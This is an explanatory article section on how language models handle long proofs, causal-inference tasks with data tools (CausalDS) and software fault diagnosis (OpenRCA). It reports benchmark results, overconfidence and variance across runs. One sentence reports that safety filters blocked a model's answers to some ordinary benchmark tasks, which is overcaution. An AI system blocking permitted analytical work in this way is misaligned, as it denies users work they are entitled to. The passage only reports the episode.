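Models do far better on research problems that are known to have short solutions. In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten problems with human solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36 in total. A system that made many calls to the same model solved nine but cost $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, an open model, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer.

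### What follows for long chains of reasoning?

These results show that language models can build long, new chains of reasoning. Nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before, and the argument isn't a familiar one with the names changed.

A defender of the claim could reply that the model only recombined known techniques. This has some support. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Adamczewski and Bloom note that it can be hard to judge how much of an AI solution was already in the literature, but they also say that recombining known results can be legitimate research. Human mathematicians work this way too. And the claim was that models can't join steps they already know into a long, unfamiliar chain.

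The checking matters a great deal, though. Rubinstein's check of the original proof covered 1,484,729 declarations, which are definitions and proved statements, some of them from Mathlib. If a model wrote that many without any checking and had a 99.999% chance of getting each one right, the chance of no mistakes would be about one in 2.8 million. A model using Lean doesn't need to be even that reliable, because Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can try again. A model can therefore produce an enormous proof and still fail on long synthetic chains that it has to work through unaided.

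It is less safe to generalize from proofs to causal reasoning. New facts can overturn a causal conclusion, but not a conclusion that follows from a set of axioms. In the zorbin story, we conclude that the ulm would have survived without zorbin, but we must withdraw that conclusion if we learn that somebody had already switched off the dral by hand. Checking a causal explanation therefore requires looking for what it leaves out, which a program that checks each stated step can't do. Lean also can't establish that dust on a mirror hid a comet, because that depends on the physical state of the mirror.

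However, if a question supplies a complete causal model, the answer can be deduced, and a program can check it. The mathematical results make it implausible that language models can't do this kind of reasoning in principle. They are much weaker evidence about whether a language model can choose the right causal model for a real situation.

### Causal questions with real data tools

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, test both abilities together. They build each problem in four steps:

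1. A program draws a causal graph, starting from a pattern such as a chain, a fork or a hidden common cause, and sometimes attaches further patterns to it.
2. A language model names the variables and writes a story about them. An audit then compares the story with the graph.
3. The program generates a table of data from hidden rules. In harder versions, it replaces some important variables with several noisy measurements of each.
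4. The model under test receives the story and the data, writes and runs code, and either answers or declines to answer.

Declining to answer is sometimes correct, because an effect may not be identifiable, meaning that even the causal graph and unlimited data of the kind supplied would not determine it. In one example, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil drainage, which nobody has measured, confounds any comparison of irrigated and dry fields.

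CLadder's answer key for the question about sisters and cholesterol uses a method that would here divide the subsidy's effect on erosion by its effect on irrigation. This gives irrigation's average effect over all farms only under extra assumptions, for instance that irrigation affects every field equally. The story supplies none, so the right response is that the effect can't be determined. Leban and colleagues found that the most common reasoning error was to claim, usually because of a variable like the subsidy, that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't. A model that had learned CLadder's method as a fixed recipe would make the same mistake.

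Twelve models took a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200 tasks, each three times. The table shows five of the models. "Decisions" are tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, including whether to decline. Lower numerical error is better.

| Model | Decisions, realistic exam | Decisions, hard exam | Typical numerical error, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% | 0.155 |
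| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% | 0.125 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% | 0.121 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% | 0.437 |

Safety filters blocked Claude's answers to some tasks on the realistic exam, so its score there is unfairly low. The researchers screened such tasks out of the hard exam.

Every model recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, whether the graph was a chain or more complicated. On ReplaySCM, models often failed to work out a hidden structure from data. These models now read a described structure easily, but they find it harder to decide what follows from it. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

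The models were also overconfident. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but every model's intervals did so less often. In three-quarters of the misses, the interval was centred near the true value but was too narrow to include it. GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions on the hard exam but ranked fourth overall, mainly because of its intervals.

### What tools and repeated attempts change

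A mathematician can run a model a hundred times and keep the one proof that Lean accepts. An analyst who gets three different estimates of a causal effect has no such check for picking the right one. So the same model can be very useful for proofs but unreliable for estimating causal effects.

On the hard exam in CausalDS, GLM 5.3 got 90% of the decisions right in at least one of its three runs, but only 68% in all three. The lower figure is a better guide to whether anyone should rely on the model, though the higher one would matter if something could pick out the correct run. GPT-6 Astra was steadier, at 95% and 87%. In a smaller test with ten attempts per task, its success on decisions barely varied between attempts, although its intervals still varied a lot.

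When a model writes a script to estimate an effect, the script does the calculation, but the model still has to understand the story, choose a valid method and notice when the output makes no sense. A good score is therefore evidence of how well the model reasons with code, which is what most users care about, but it doesn't show how long a causal chain the model could follow without it.

More work with the tools did not reliably help. Leban and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the number of tokens a model used and its score. On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra used about 16,000 tokens per task and GLM 5.3 used about a million. Some models write one script and read the result, while others go back to the data many times. Software errors caused the fewest failures.

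### Finding the cause of a software failure

Software failures are a good source of real causal chains. Suppose a disk fills up, so a database stops saving records. Requests pile up, and a payment page times out. The alarm goes off there, three links away from the cause. The chain may also have a blocker, such as a backup database that would have taken over if someone hadn't disabled it the week before.

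*OpenRCA*, published by Xu and colleagues in 2025, tests fault diagnosis on 335 failures from three business software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and other records. Models have to identify some combination of when the failure began, which component caused it and why. Claude 3.5, using an agent designed for the task, solved 11.3% of the cases. That model is from 2024, so the score doesn't measure what current models can do.

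Progress in mathematics doesn't guarantee equal progress in fault diagnosis. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into separate indexes for different subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. This evidence is indirect because software engineering covers much more than diagnosis.

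*OpenRCA* scores models on identifying the origin of a failure, not the path from it to the symptoms. A model could name the full disk because full disks are a common cause, without working out how it could stop a payment page. A model could also trace most of the path correctly and get no credit because it stopped one link short of the origin.

Unlike a model given only old records, an engineer with a live system can test a diagnosis by intervening. If clearing the disk brings the payment page back, a full disk was probably the cause. Such tests are the closest thing causal explanation has to a proof checker, but they can mislead. Restarting a server, for example, often makes a fault disappear for a few hours without removing its cause.
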